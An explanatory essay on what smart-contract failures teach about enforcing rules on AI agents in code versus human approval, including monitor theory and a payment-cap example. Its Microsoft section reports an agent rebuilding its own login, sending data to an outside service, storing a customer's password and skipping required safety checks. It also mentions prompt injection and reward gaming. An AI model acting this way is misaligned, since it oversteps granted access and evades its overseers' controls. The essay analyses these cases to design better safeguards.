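# What smart contract failures teach about hard-coding rules for AI agents

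## Smart contracts, AI agents and the claim under test

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain. It holds assets and moves them automatically when its coded conditions are met. People have entrusted billions of dollars to these programs since the Ethereum blockchain went live in 2015, and some of them have lost money while running exactly as written.

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task, for example by making payments or changing files. Agents make mistakes, and outsiders can trick them, so anyone who uses one has to limit what it can do. Some researchers and engineers argue that it is safer to limit an agent with rules enforced in code than to have a person approve its actions. Smart contracts have tested a similar idea for more than a decade.

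### How a smart contract works

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions kept by many computers, usually with no bank, company or government in charge. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), an introduction from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes how it works. Users sign each transaction with a private cryptographic key. The network groups transactions into blocks, and every block after the first carries a cryptographic link to the one before it. Anyone who alters an old entry breaks that link, and the other participants, who hold their own copies, can see the break. An entry becomes harder to change as more blocks are added after it.

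Ethereum stores programs, called smart contracts, as well as payments on such a record. Nick Szabo described the idea in 1994, before Ethereum existed. He compared smart contracts to a vending machine, which gives a snack to anyone who puts in the right money, without a shop assistant having to agree to the sale. *Introduction to smart contracts*, a beginners' guide on ethereum.org, still uses this comparison.

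According to the developers' version of *Introduction to smart contracts*, a contract on Ethereum consists of code and data at its own address, and it can hold a balance like a person's account. No user controls the contract, and people use it by sending transactions that call its functions. The computers that process Ethereum's transactions all run the same code on the same data and must reach the same result. If a condition in the code fails, for example because the payment is too small, the call has no effect.

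Developers cannot edit a program after deploying it to its address, even to fix a flaw. A completed transfer is also hard to undo, because no bank can reverse it and the money comes back only if its new holder sends it. Thieves seldom do, and *Smart contract security*, another ethereum.org guide, describes stolen assets as mostly irrecoverable. The remaining remedy is a hard fork, a drastic step in which people change the blockchain's own rules or history, but only for those who adopt the new software. Ethereum's users did this in 2016 after an attacker drained The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract.

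### One sale, from deposit to payout

The documentation for Vyper, a programming language for smart contracts, includes *Safe Remote Purchases*, a small escrow contract for a buyer and a seller who do not trust each other. It is a teaching example, and the documentation warns against using it for real business without review. If the item costs $100 (the actual contract uses ether, Ethereum's currency), the sale goes as follows.

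1. The seller publishes the contract and deposits $200, twice the price. Until somebody buys, the seller can cancel and take the $200 back.
2. The buyer pays in $200, which is the price plus a $100 deposit. The contract now holds $400, and cancelling no longer works.
3. The seller ships the item.
4. The buyer sends a transaction confirming receipt. The code checks that the message comes from the buyer, returns $100 to the buyer and pays the remaining $300 to the seller.

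The deposits give both sides a reason to complete the trade. A buyer who keeps the goods and stays silent forfeits $100, and a seller who never ships risks $200.

But the code cannot check whether a parcel arrived. If it never comes, the buyer can stay silent and lose the whole $200, or falsely confirm delivery and recover $100. Confirming costs the buyer less, but it pays the seller in full for goods the buyer never received. The contract also provides no refund when both sides agree that the courier lost the parcel. The $400 stays in the contract until the buyer confirms, and if the buyer has lost the key to the account, it stays there permanently.

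Developers have several ways to handle gaps like these. One is an oracle, a service that supplies a smart contract with outside facts, such as prices. Here it could report the courier's delivery record. The contract cannot look up the record itself, because the computers that run it might make the same query at different moments, get different answers and end up with conflicting records of what the contract did. The drawback of an oracle, Collins explains in *Oracles*, is that the contract executes correctly only if the data are correct, and its users must trust whoever provides them.

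A multisignature wallet is an account that moves funds only when a set number of key holders sign. If signatures from any two of the buyer, seller and arbitrator could release the money, two of them could settle the case of the lost parcel. A pause function built into a contract lets named parties stop some or all of its operations, for example to refuse new purchases after somebody finds a flaw.

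An upgradeable contract lets an authorised party replace its logic after release. Commonly, a fixed contract holds the balances and forwards every call to a second contract that contains the rules, and an upgrade changes the forwarding address. A timelock is a compulsory delay between the approval of a change and its taking effect. It gives users who dislike the new rules time to withdraw their money, but *Upgrading smart contracts* acknowledges that it also holds up urgent repairs.

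Most of these devices let people intervene, because someone holds the keys or can press the switch. *Smart contract security* notes that users must then trust developers not to press the switch for their own benefit. A smart contract in actual use therefore seldom runs entirely without human judgement, and any assessment of its record has to consider who could intervene.

### Two ways to limit an AI agent

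An employer could give an AI agent that books business travel a prepaid card with $500 on it. The card issuer's system would decline a $501 charge no matter how good the agent's reasons were. This is a code-enforced constraint, a limit that software or hardware outside the agent applies to every action, whatever the agent intends. The employer could instead have the agent show each booking to a member of staff and wait for a click. This is human approval, a step at which a person must accept an action before it takes effect.

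The card lets through a $450 ticket to the wrong city. The member of staff may well spot the mistake, or may approve the fortieth booking of the day without reading it. Blockchain users know this second weakness as "blind signing", where people approve a transaction without understanding what it will do because their wallets show them raw data that hardly anyone can read. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) also raises the possibility that an agent might deceive the person into rubber-stamping a transaction. The paper still recommends human approval for transactions that look anomalous, alongside spending limits and multisignature controls.

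Telling the agent in writing never to spend more than $500 is a request rather than either of these things. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) starts from the point that text alone cannot make an agent comply, since the agent may err, follow instructions hidden in something it reads, or pursue different interests. The paper proposes a framework that makes agreed constraints enforceable. It belongs to a line of proposals for binding AI by proof that also includes the "provable contracts" of Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro.

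### What the proponents argue

Carlson (2019), in *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology*, made an early argument for smart contracts based on speed. Carlson expected self-improving AI to reach a point where a hostile system could arise within a fraction of a second, before any person could notice. Human monitoring would then be useless, so Carlson proposed smart contracts instead, as one of eleven "axioms" for safe AI. A more advanced generation of AI would have to license key components from the previous one before it could take over, and the licence would depend on satisfying the older generation's values. Each component would not start, or would shut down, if anyone with a stake in the contract detected a breach. Carlson borrowed the idea of stopping by default from cell biology, where a dividing cell halts at each checkpoint unless it passes the tests.

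Much of this rests on the idea that nobody can alter what a blockchain stores. That protects a rule's wording from changes, but the wording still has to be right, and Carlson's definition of morality shows how difficult that is. The proposal defines moral conduct as voluntary exchange, without force or fraud, and Carlson concedes that under this definition an AI might gain unlimited resources simply by persuading enough people to hand them over. Carlson also grants that no general procedure can determine whether a program does what its designers intended, and recommends extensive simulation instead.

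The Protocol Institute, a research organisation that grew out of a programme funded by the Ethereum Foundation, argues for hard-coded rules in agents that companies already use. Its *Constitutional software* distinguishes guardrails that only instruct the model from guardrails that prevent an action. Under its test, a guardrail is hard if an agent completely taken over by an attacker still cannot do the dangerous thing. If the outcome depends on the model behaving well, the guardrail is only a suggestion.

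The institute thinks seven controls pass the test. They include an isolated machine for running the agent's code, a list of the only internet addresses it may contact, passwords that expire within minutes, a spending ceiling that software checks before each call, multisignature wallets, and the blockchain's own protection against spending the same money twice. The institute acknowledges that each control leaves something open. A budget limits how much an agent spends but doesn't ensure that it spends wisely. And if someone gets an agent to send a valid payment to the wrong party, the blockchain's guarantees produce "a perfectly final, irreversible mistake".

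The institute's design requires a human signature for high-risk actions, such as wiring funds or deleting data, even though the institute assumes that agents act faster than any reviewer can read. The request for approval must reach the signer through a channel that the agent cannot imitate. In one suggested arrangement, an agent holds one of three keys to a company treasury, an automated checker holds another, and a person holds the third for amounts above a threshold.

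Microsoft supplies the version with the most operating experience behind it. Mehta (2026), in *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*, draws on a year of running Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. Mehta, an engineering manager at the company, describes four incidents, none of which involved an attacker:

- The agent's access token for a code repository expired. It read its own source code, rebuilt the login procedure and prompted a researcher to complete the login, then saved the new tokens for reuse.
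- Lacking a tool to read a screenshot, it sent the image to a free text-recognition service on the public internet.
- It found a customer's password and saved it to memory, with a note never to use it.
- It had orders to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. A logging service failed after the third, and the agent went ahead because the situation resembled an earlier one in which shutting down had been safe.

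Mehta concludes from these that "if the environment permits it, the agent will eventually do it", and that controls belong where the agent can't inspect or change them. Microsoft moved the agent's code into an isolated machine with no real passwords. A separate program adds the password to each approved request as it leaves the machine.

This system also keeps human approval. At present the agent may read freely, every change needs a person's consent, and the system blocks deletions outright. Mehta wants to loosen this, arguing that if a person must approve every meaningful action, "the human is still operating the system one click at a time". An independent guard would score each action by what it does, what it touches and how good the evidence for it is, and would pass only the risky ones to a person. Mehta calls this the least settled part of the design. The guard would also differ from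 a vending machine, because weighing evidence takes a kind of judgement.

The incidents support the case for outside controls, but the support is limited because one company chose the examples. They give less clear evidence about human review. In the first, a person could have stopped the agent but apparently completed the login. In the last, the shutdown took a path that the approval policy didn't intercept, so no reviewer had the chance to object. An approval step is also code, written to make an action wait, and it can have gaps like other code.

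Carlson comes closest to replacing people altogether. The Protocol Institute and Microsoft want code to settle most actions and people to settle a few, so the practical disagreement is about which actions people should settle.

### Four questions for the evidence

"Safer" can mean several things, and a system can be safer in one sense but not in another. It is easy to mistake evidence about one sense for evidence about another. Four questions distinguish these senses.

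1. Does the code enforce the rule every time? Microsoft's engineers found that an action they had blocked in one tool was still available to the agent through another. A rule with a way round it fails this test however well its authors wrote it.
2. Does the rule match what its authors meant? A precise statement of what a program must or must not do is a specification, and a specification can be wrong. It then leaves room for an exploit within the rules: an action that the code accepts as valid but that its authors or users did not intend to allow. In the escrow sale, a seller could ship an empty box and count on the buyer to confirm receipt for the sake of $100.
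3. What happens when something unforeseen occurs? The courier loses the parcel, or the logging service fails after the third check. It matters then whether anyone can step in, how fast, and what the same power could do in the wrong hands.
4. How well does human approval do on the same task? A list of failed contracts cannot show that people would have done better. Mehta, for one, gives no figures for how often reviewers caught or missed a bad action.

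Much of the enthusiasm for code seems to rest on a strong answer to the first question. Blockchains do very well on that question, but the escrow example shows that this settles little about the second and third.

### Where the comparison is weak

A smart contract faces attackers from outside, who can read its code and call its public functions but have no part in running it. An agent's limits must also hold against the agent itself, which works continuously inside the system and may try another route whenever one is closed, without any ill will. The agent that rebuilt its own login procedure, for example, was only trying to finish its task. In this respect, hard-coding rules for agents is probably harder than the record of smart contracts suggests.

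Smart contract failures may also understate how hard it is to write rules for AI agents. Contracts mostly guard money, and the blockchain records who holds how much, so a programmer can write "pay out no more than the balance" and the computers can check it. Nobody can write "delete only the files that no one needs" with the same precision. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes smart contracts that would withhold an agent's payment if its work broke set limits. This method suits caps on computing power, but the paper concedes that a contract cannot assess the quality of complex work and would need an AI judge to act as an oracle and return a pass or a fail. The contract would then enforce the judge's verdict even if it was wrong.

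Other differences point the opposite way. Anyone can attack a public contract and keep what they take, whereas most companies' agents are not open to the public. A company can also tighten its agent's limits the day it finds a gap, as Microsoft did, while a contract without an upgrade mechanism cannot be changed. Failures that came from frozen code are therefore weaker evidence against limits that someone can revise. They apply fully where an agent trades directly through smart contracts, because its payments there are as final as anyone else's.

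## Theory: what rules fixed in advance can and cannot enforce

Anyone who writes a limit for an AI agent must decide in advance how it will apply to later situations. Economists and legal scholars have studied this problem in ordinary contracts for decades. Computer scientists have proved related results about which rules a monitoring program can enforce and which facts about programs no general method can establish.

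### Why contracts leave gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) shows how much a simple contract omits, using the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably wouldn't want to require delivery after a hurricane had wiped out the crop, or payment for rotten peas, but the contract contains neither exception. To cover everything, they would need what economists call a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that specifies what each action earns in every possible state of the world.

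Nobody can foresee every event, and drafting contract terms for the foreseeable ones takes time and money. Some facts that matter to the parties would be too expensive for a court to verify. Parties also leave gaps on purpose, because they expect to know more later and would rather renegotiate then or let a judge decide with better information. An incomplete contract can therefore be sensible even for people with good lawyers.

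Ordinary contracts work despite their gaps because courts and custom supply the missing terms. Suppose a firm pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and the contract doesn't mention vases. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it, since breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. A rule against breaking vases would not fully fix this, because most people would break the vase if the boxes held equipment for trauma patients and time was short, though perhaps not if the patients considered it sacred.

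Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designing an AI system's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour during training, is like drafting a contract. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, not anticipating that it would learn to circle round the targets collecting points without ever finishing the race. Reward functions also have gaps because engineering time is limited, as drafting time is, and because some goals are beyond what engineers know how to train for, much as some terms are beyond what a court can verify. The paper concludes that errors in reward functions are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". It conjectures that any robust solution will need AI that can consult a community's norms, as the worker does with the vase.

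This argument concerns objectives, and a spending cap is not an objective. A flawed objective rewards the system for exploiting the flaw. Because a cap gives the agent no such incentive, its gaps do harm only when something else, such as a badly worded task or an attacker's instructions, leads the agent to spend in ways the cap doesn't cover.

Code also handles gaps worse than a written contract does. If a written contract doesn't mention hurricanes, the parties can see the gap and ask a judge to fill it. Code produces a result for every action, including those its developers never imagined, so a gap leads to a wrong result that may go unnoticed. The Atlanta Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, notes in *Notes from the Vault* that proponents of smart contracts hope to save on lawyers and on interpretation by courts. But lawyers and judges are the people who would have supplied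 the missing terms. Developers can restore some of that human judgment by allowing upgrades, which work like renegotiation, or by giving an arbitrator a key to act as a judge.

Economists usually deal with an incomplete contract by settling who will decide the cases it doesn't cover. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole that separates formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, the capacity to make it in practice. A person who approves an AI agent's actions without being able to understand them has only formal authority. Leaving the gaps to a human reviewer therefore helps only if the reviewer knows enough to decide.

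As tasks grow broader, rules fixed in advance will probably leave more decisions uncovered. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect users to give instructions as general as "go make $1 million", and say it is unclear whether those users will be able to reliably limit what the agent does.

### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which rules a monitor can enforce if it observes a program step by step and can only halt it. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way. A payment system that declines an AI agent's purchase lets the agent continue, but the result still applies because declining a step instead of halting the program does not enlarge the set of enforceable rules.

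Such a monitor has a record of what the program has done and sees what it is about to do. It has no information about later steps. Schneider proved that it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose every violation is already visible in some finite stretch of the run. Formally, let Γ be the set of runs that a rule permits, σ any run, and σ[..i] the first i steps of that run. The rule is a safety property if

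σ ∉ Γ ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ.

So if a run breaks the rule, the violation becomes certain at some step, and no later step can undo it. The monitor needs such a step because it has to halt the program based only on the steps taken so far.

"Only the payroll clerk may open the salary file" is a safety property because a run violates it at a definite point, when anyone else tries to open the file. The monitor can halt the program there. "Every customer who pays receives the service" is not a safety property, because a violation never becomes certain. The seller might still deliver tomorrow, however long the customer has waited. After a payment, a monitor can at most block everything the seller tries except serving that customer. It can't stop the seller from doing nothing, which is why the escrow sale relies on deposits.

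A deadline makes a violation detectable, but halting the program still may not prevent it. "The customer receives the service by noon on Friday" is a safety property, because at noon anyone can see whether the seller has kept to it. But halting the seller's program at 11:59 does not help, since the deadline will still pass. A monitor that can only halt programs therefore also cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that no user may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource.

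Later researchers proved that a monitor can enforce more if it can also insert its own actions. For instance, a smart contract that holds the customer's money could let the customer reclaim it after the deadline, but it still could not deliver the service.

An enforceable rule is not necessarily useful. A monitor that blocks everything complies with every rule that halting can enforce, but it stops all useful work. A rule also covers only the steps its writers identified. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. This rule works only if the definition of "send" includes every way of sending, even those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Microsoft's engineers encountered this problem when their agent could perform a blocked action through a second tool.

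### What Rice's theorem rules out

A monitor checks an agent's actions as they come. Knowing before the agent starts that it will never attempt a harmful action would be better still. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a theorem that limits when this is possible. No general procedure can decide a non-trivial question about what programs compute, where "non-trivial" means that the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "delete", which a simple search can answer.

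The proof works by showing that a procedure of this kind would also solve a problem known to be unsolvable. Suppose someone had a checker that could take any program and always report correctly whether it would ever pay a stranger. Now take any program M and any input w, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run M on w in isolation, so that M itself cannot pay anyone.
2. If M finishes, pay a stranger $1.

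The new program pays a stranger exactly when M finishes, so the checker could tell us whether any program ever stops on any input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem, so the checker cannot exist. An appendix to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the general proof, which has the same structure. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) applies the theorem to AI by treating a model as a program and alignment as the verdict of a "judge function" on its outputs. Under these definitions, no procedure can decide for every possible model whether it would pass.

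But a developer usually needs the answer for only one program. Consider a program that pays $10 to the same charity whatever request it receives. Anyone who reads it can prove that it never pays a stranger, and Rice's theorem doesn't rule that out. Schneider discusses proof-carrying code, a method that relies on such proofs. The supplier sends a program with a proof that it obeys a given rule, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. The recipient doesn't have to judge every program correctly, because it can refuse any program that lacks a valid proof. This means some harmless programs will never run because nobody found a proof for them.

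Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, questions how far Rice's theorem applies even to arbitrary machines. Alfonseca and colleagues had used the theorem to argue that nobody could decide whether an arbitrary AI would stay contained. Fox built a formal theory of machine traits, such as being contained or moral, and found that the theorem cannot in general settle whether a trait is decidable. This result leaves open whether such traits are decidable and provides no method for deciding them.

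People also invoke the halting problem when the real difficulty is the amount of computation required. In 2016 there was a plan to block Ethereum transactions that would move the money taken from The DAO. The network's computers would have had to run a transaction to find out whether it moved the money, and attackers could have flooded them with transactions that took a lot of computation. Gerard's *The DAO* argues that the plan would have required solving the halting problem. Strictly it would not, because Ethereum limits the computation in each transaction, so every run ends.

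For AI agents, Rice's theorem if anything favours the design that the proponents recommend. Developers cannot currently prove how an agent built on a large language model will behave in every situation, but they can easily prove things about a few lines of code that compare a payment with $100. So it makes sense to leave the agent unproved and put a small, proved checker between it and the money. The guarantee covers only what passes through the checker and only what its rule expresses.

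### A payment cap in numbers

Suppose a small firm has an AI agent that pays its bills. Software outside the agent enforces two rules. No payment may exceed $100, and every payee must be on a list of three: a stationer, a courier and a cleaning company. Assume the software works perfectly and the agent cannot bypass it.

Both rules are safety properties. They prevent a $5,000 payment to anyone and a $1 payment to a stranger, even if an attacker has taken full control of the agent. But they do not limit the total, because the agent can make any number of payments of up to $100. At one payment a minute, it could spend $6,000 an hour, or $144,000 a day. This could happen without an attacker if the agent wrongly treated each payment as failed and kept retrying.

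A cumulative cap closes this gap. If the firm adds a limit of $1,000 a day, the software keeps a running total and declines any payment that would exceed the limit. The agent can then spend at most $1,000 a day and $30,000 in a 30-day month, however many payments it attempts. The wording still matters. If the total resets at midnight, the agent can make ten $100 payments just before midnight and ten just after, spending $2,000 in about twenty minutes. A limit on any 24-hour period would prevent this. And if the firm runs five copies of the agent, each with its own running total, the daily maximum becomes $5,000.

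| What the agent does in one day | $100 cap and payee list | With the $1,000 daily cap as well |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to pay the stationer $5,000 at once | Blocked | Blocked |
| Tries to pay a stranger $1 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Tries to pay the stationer $100 fifty times | $5,000 leaves the account | $1,000 leaves the account |
| Pays the same $90 invoice twice | $180 leaves the account | $180 leaves the account |
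| Pays $90 for paper that never arrives | $90 leaves the account | $90 leaves the account |
| Fails to pay the cleaning company | Nothing stops it | Nothing stops it |

The caps and the list refer only to amounts, payees and dates, so they cannot express what is wrong in the last three cases. If the software also received invoice numbers, it could reject a second payment of the same invoice, and an oracle the firm trusted could report whether the paper had arrived. The unpaid cleaners are a harder case, because blocking payments cannot get them paid. Simple software cannot test whether the agent is following "buy only what the office needs", so the firm has to leave that to the agent's judgement or to a person.

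The daily cap does, however, limit losses from causes that programmers cannot specify in code. Duplicate invoices, missing paper and frauds nobody has thought of yet can together take at most $1,000 a day from the account. This is an advantage of fixed limits, but a daily cap on deleted files would protect a firm less well, because one file can matter more than a thousand others.

Each limit also blocks some legitimate business. The $100 cap rejects a genuine invoice for $120. Raising the cap to $200 would let that invoice through but would also double the most a single wrong payment can cost.

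### Stating the intent more than once

In June 2016, just after the attack on The DAO, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin defined theft from a smart contract as a difference between implementation and intent in *Thinking About Smart Contract Security* (Buterin, 2016). If the code did exactly what its users wanted, the "theft" would be a donation. But intent is hard to write down. A rule against taking 10,000 ether from a fund has to allow a payment that the fund approved in return for a valuable service. It then has to account for someone manipulating the approval process. Buterin suspected that a full list of such conditions could grow so long that it would itself contain a bug.

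In February 2026 Buterin applied this idea to security in general. Shibu reports in *Ethereum’s Vitalik Buterin offers new blueprint for crypto security* that Buterin now defines security as narrowing the gap between what the user intends and what the system does. Even sending one ether to Bob involves assumptions. The software identifies Bob by an address or a key, which may belong to an impostor or be controlled by a thief. After a hard fork, people may also disagree about which version of the blockchain carries the real ether.

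Since no single statement captures the intent, Buterin recommends using several overlapping ones and having the system act only when all of them agree. Okoth (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin Explains How Crypto Can Protect Users*, describes some of the methods. A user can preview a transaction's effects in a simulation, or state the expected outcome along with the action so that the transaction goes through only if the two match. A language model can judge whether a payment looks normal for a particular user, though Buterin insists that it must never be the sole judge. Multisignature wallets and formal verification are also among the methods, but Bankless (2026) reports that Buterin warned in May that proofs, too, can miss critical assumptions.

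Schneider's work supports part of this advice. Several monitors running together permit only what all of them permit, so adding one never lets more through, though it may not block more either. Two checks that each miss one bad payment in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their mistakes are unrelated, but still one in ten if they miss the same payments.

This could easily happen in the bill-paying firm. A thief posing as the stationer emails a new account number, and a clerk enters it in the payee list. The software finds the account on the list, the simulation shows $90 going to "Stationer" as the user expects, and a language model does not flag a purchase of paper. All three checks rely on the same false entry. A phone call to the stationer, using the number on an old invoice, would be a separate check because it does not depend on the list.

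*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a dialogue about computer security, has an example of the same error. One character wants to protect a file of passwords by encrypting it. The other objects that the computer must then store the decryption key, which an attacker may also be able to steal, so encryption "just duplicates the problem at one remove". The better design is to never store the passwords on the computer.

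Shared mistakes may be a particular problem when AI systems check one another. Hadfield and Koh warn that AI agents' errors could be more correlated than people's, because firms may deploy many copies of the same agent. A trick that fools an agent could then fool a reviewer built on the same model. Human checks can also fail together, since one misleading screen can deceive every signer of a multisignature wallet. ChainSecurity, a firm that audits smart contracts, considers the alerts and simulations in today's wallets a stopgap. It says attackers often get around them, and overwhelmed users skip them even more often. The firm sells security services and gives no figures, but its claim is a plausible reason to doubt that every new warning works as another check.

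Overlapping checks also cause more false alarms. If each of two independent checks wrongly rejects one good payment in twenty, together they reject nearly one in ten. This supports another part of Buterin's proposal, to keep routine actions easy and reserve the extra checks for risky ones, such as unusually large transfers or payments to new addresses.

### How often the gaps matter

Theory can show that a gap in the rules exists, but not how often it will cause a loss. A firm might run its agent for years without paying an invoice twice, or lose $1,000 on the first day. The frequency depends largely on how hard someone searches for the gap and how much they can gain from it, and theorems don't measure either.

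An avoidable mistake can do as much damage as an unavoidable gap. Buterin's 2016 list of early Ethereum failures includes mixed-up names in the code and gambling contracts that left supposedly secret data public. Competent programmers could have prevented both. Only one category, which included The DAO, led people to argue about whether the weakness was a bug at all.

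## Case reports: contracts that failed while running as written

Four failures between 2016 and 2026 show how gaps in fixed rules cause losses. In each case, the software carried out its instructions, and nobody stole a key or broke the cryptography. Losses to the people who relied on the software ranged from a few million dollars to tens of billions.

### The DAO, 2016

The DAO was an investment fund without managers. In the spring of 2016 its members sent about $150 million in ether to a smart contract in exchange for tokens that let them vote on which projects to finance. A member who disagreed with the majority could "split" by moving their share into a new fund called a child DAO. The designers included this function to protect members, as Techdirt's *Lessons From The Downfall Of A $150M Crowdfunded Experiment In Decentralized Governance* (2016) points out.

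The split function sent out a member's share before updating the member's balance. Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) compares this to a cash machine that hands over money before it updates the account. The order does no harm at a real machine because a customer can't start a second withdrawal during the first, but in The DAO the customer could be another program, which could. If a member's share was $100, each request that arrived before the update drew another $100 because the recorded balance was still $100. On June 17, 2016, an attacker used this flaw to move about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $60 million, into a child DAO.

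The designers clearly meant each member to receive one share, once. The total paid to a member should therefore never exceed the member's share. This is an invariant, a condition that must stay true at every step of a program's execution. It is also a safety property in Schneider's sense, so code could have enforced it. But the contract never checked it, and it held only as long as nobody interrupted a payment halfway.

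An open letter, supposedly from the attacker, then claimed that the 3,641,694 ether was rightfully theirs and thanked The DAO for the "feature" that rewarded splitting with extra ether. It quoted The DAO's terms, which said that "The DAO's code controls and sets forth all terms of The DAO Creation" and that any explanation in ordinary language was merely educational. The full text is in *Ethereum*, a mailing-list post by a user called "nettime's substance investor" (2016). Gerard thinks the letter was probably a prank, but its argument doesn't depend on who wrote it. If the code contained all the terms, the withdrawal complied with them, and calling it theft meant appealing to an intention that the terms had made irrelevant.

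The DAO had human curators who had to approve the addresses that received the fund's money. Varma, who writes a blog on financial markets, notes that a member could split into a child DAO with a new curator, and the attack used a split. Someone watching the payouts would probably have noticed the same share being paid out repeatedly.

Daian (2016), in *Analysis of the DAO exploit*, found that The DAO's creators already knew about the dangerous pattern in its code and had fixed it in a planned update. Three researchers had called for a moratorium on The DAO on May 27, and a blogger described this type of attack on June 9. On June 12, five days before the attack began, Stephan Tual, an executive at Slock.it, the company promoting the fund, announced that no DAO funds were at risk.

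The code locked a child DAO's money for 28 days, which gave people time to respond. Buterin credited this delay with greatly reducing the damage. A group of friendly hackers known as Robin Hood used the time to "in essence, steal the money back" (Fortune, 2016), with partial success. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, left the decision on a hard fork to the community, arguing in *To fork or not to fork* (2016) that "no decision is the right one".

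The hard fork took effect on July 20 and moved about 12 million ether, including what the friendly hackers had secured, to a contract from which members could reclaim their money. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that roughly 85% of miners, the operators who added new blocks to the chain at the time, were working on the new version.

A minority refused to switch, arguing that a blockchain was supposed to make results final, including unwelcome ones. They kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic. The Ethereum Foundation's *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016) explained that anyone who had owned ether before the fork now owned coins on both chains. The attacker kept the money on the old chain, so the same code and transactions produced opposite outcomes depending on which version of the software people chose to run.

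### MakerDAO, March 2020

MakerDAO is a lending system that issues a currency called Dai, which is meant to trade at $1. In March 2020, borrowers had to keep ether worth at least 150% of their loan locked in a "vault". If the ether's value fell below that level, the system auctioned it to recover the debt plus a 13% penalty, and the borrower got back whatever was left. The bidders, known as keepers, used automated programs to buy ether slightly below the market price.

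Suppose a vault held 50 ether against a loan of 5,000 Dai. It would fall below the limit once ether dropped under $150. At $130, the ether would be worth $6,500, so a fair sale would cover the $5,650 due and leave the borrower $850. But the rule was to sell to the highest bidder when time ran out, with no meaningful minimum bid. If the only bid was zero, the bidder got the ether for nothing, the borrower got nothing back, and 5,000 Dai stayed in circulation with no collateral behind it.

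The designers assumed that competition among keepers would prevent this. On March 12, 2020, as markets fell at the start of the coronavirus pandemic, ether lost 43% of its value in a day. According to Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?*, so many people tried to trade at once that the Ethereum network could not keep up, and average transaction fees rose more than sixfold. Maker's price oracle fell behind and at one point reported $166 when the real price was about $130. When it caught up, many vaults fell below the limit at the same moment.

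According to MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020), the crash triggered 4,447 auctions for about 1,200 vaults, and only about four keepers were active. One, run by the foundation behind the project, developed technical problems, and another ran out of Dai. The other two began bidding almost nothing, and for a while nobody outbid them. ForkLog cites a count of 1,462 auctions won this way, about a third of the total. CoinDesk's *For DeFi’s Sake, Maker Should Take Blame for Black Thursday Losses* (2020) nevertheless judged that the system "did not technically malfunction".

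Those auctions gave away ether worth about $8.3 million. Borrowers lost less than that, because much of the ether would have gone to repay their debts anyway. The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020) reports an estimate that they received up to $2.5 million less than working auctions would have returned. The system also had about 5.4 million Dai of unrecovered debt. To cover it, the software created and sold new MKR, the token whose holders vote on Maker's rules, which diluted existing holders' stakes.

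Anyone asked to approve the sale of $6,500 worth of ether for nothing would have refused. But there were 4,447 auctions in the roughly 36 hours of the crash, about two a minute, and the approvals would have had to travel over the same congested network. Each refusal would also have left a debt unpaid while the collateral lost value. A minimum bid written into the code would have worked faster, and Maker's users discussed one afterwards.

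People had also helped create the danger. CoinDesk reports that Maker's governance had cut the minimum time for bids from three days to ten minutes, and that angry borrowers demanded to know why. After the crash, MKR holders lengthened the auctions and raised the maximum lot from 50 to 500 ether so that a few keepers could handle more collateral. They also gained the power to suspend auctions immediately, according to Crowdfund Insider. *Quantitative analysis of makerDAOs liquidation system* (Kjaeer, 2021) found that the mechanism had worked well most of the time but struggled under stress.

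### Terra, May 2022

Like Dai, TerraUSD was meant to trade at $1, but it was not backed by borrowers' collateral. Instead, a rule in the Terra blockchain's software let anyone destroy one TerraUSD and receive $1 worth of newly created Luna, a second token, or destroy $1 worth of Luna and receive one TerraUSD. This rule was part of the blockchain itself, not a contract stored on it, but it operated just as automatically.

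The designers expected traders to keep the price at $1. If TerraUSD slipped to 98 cents, a trader could buy one, exchange it for $1 worth of newly created Luna, sell the Luna and keep 2 cents. Each exchange also reduced the supply of TerraUSD, which would push its price back up. This could work only if people were willing to buy the new Luna.

The rule promised a dollar value, so the number of Luna it created depended on Luna's price. At $80, one TerraUSD produced 0.0125 Luna. At one cent it produced 100. Suppose the market values all existing Luna at M dollars, and holders redeem U dollars' worth of TerraUSD at once. If the total value of Luna stays at M, the new tokens will be worth

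U × M / (M + U).

If Luna were worth $2 billion and holders redeemed $10 billion of TerraUSD, they would end up with about $1.67 billion, or 17 cents on the dollar. In practice Luna's market value also falls, because people sell Luna when they see the redemptions coming. TerraUSD holders therefore have good reason to get out before everyone else, as depositors do in a bank run.

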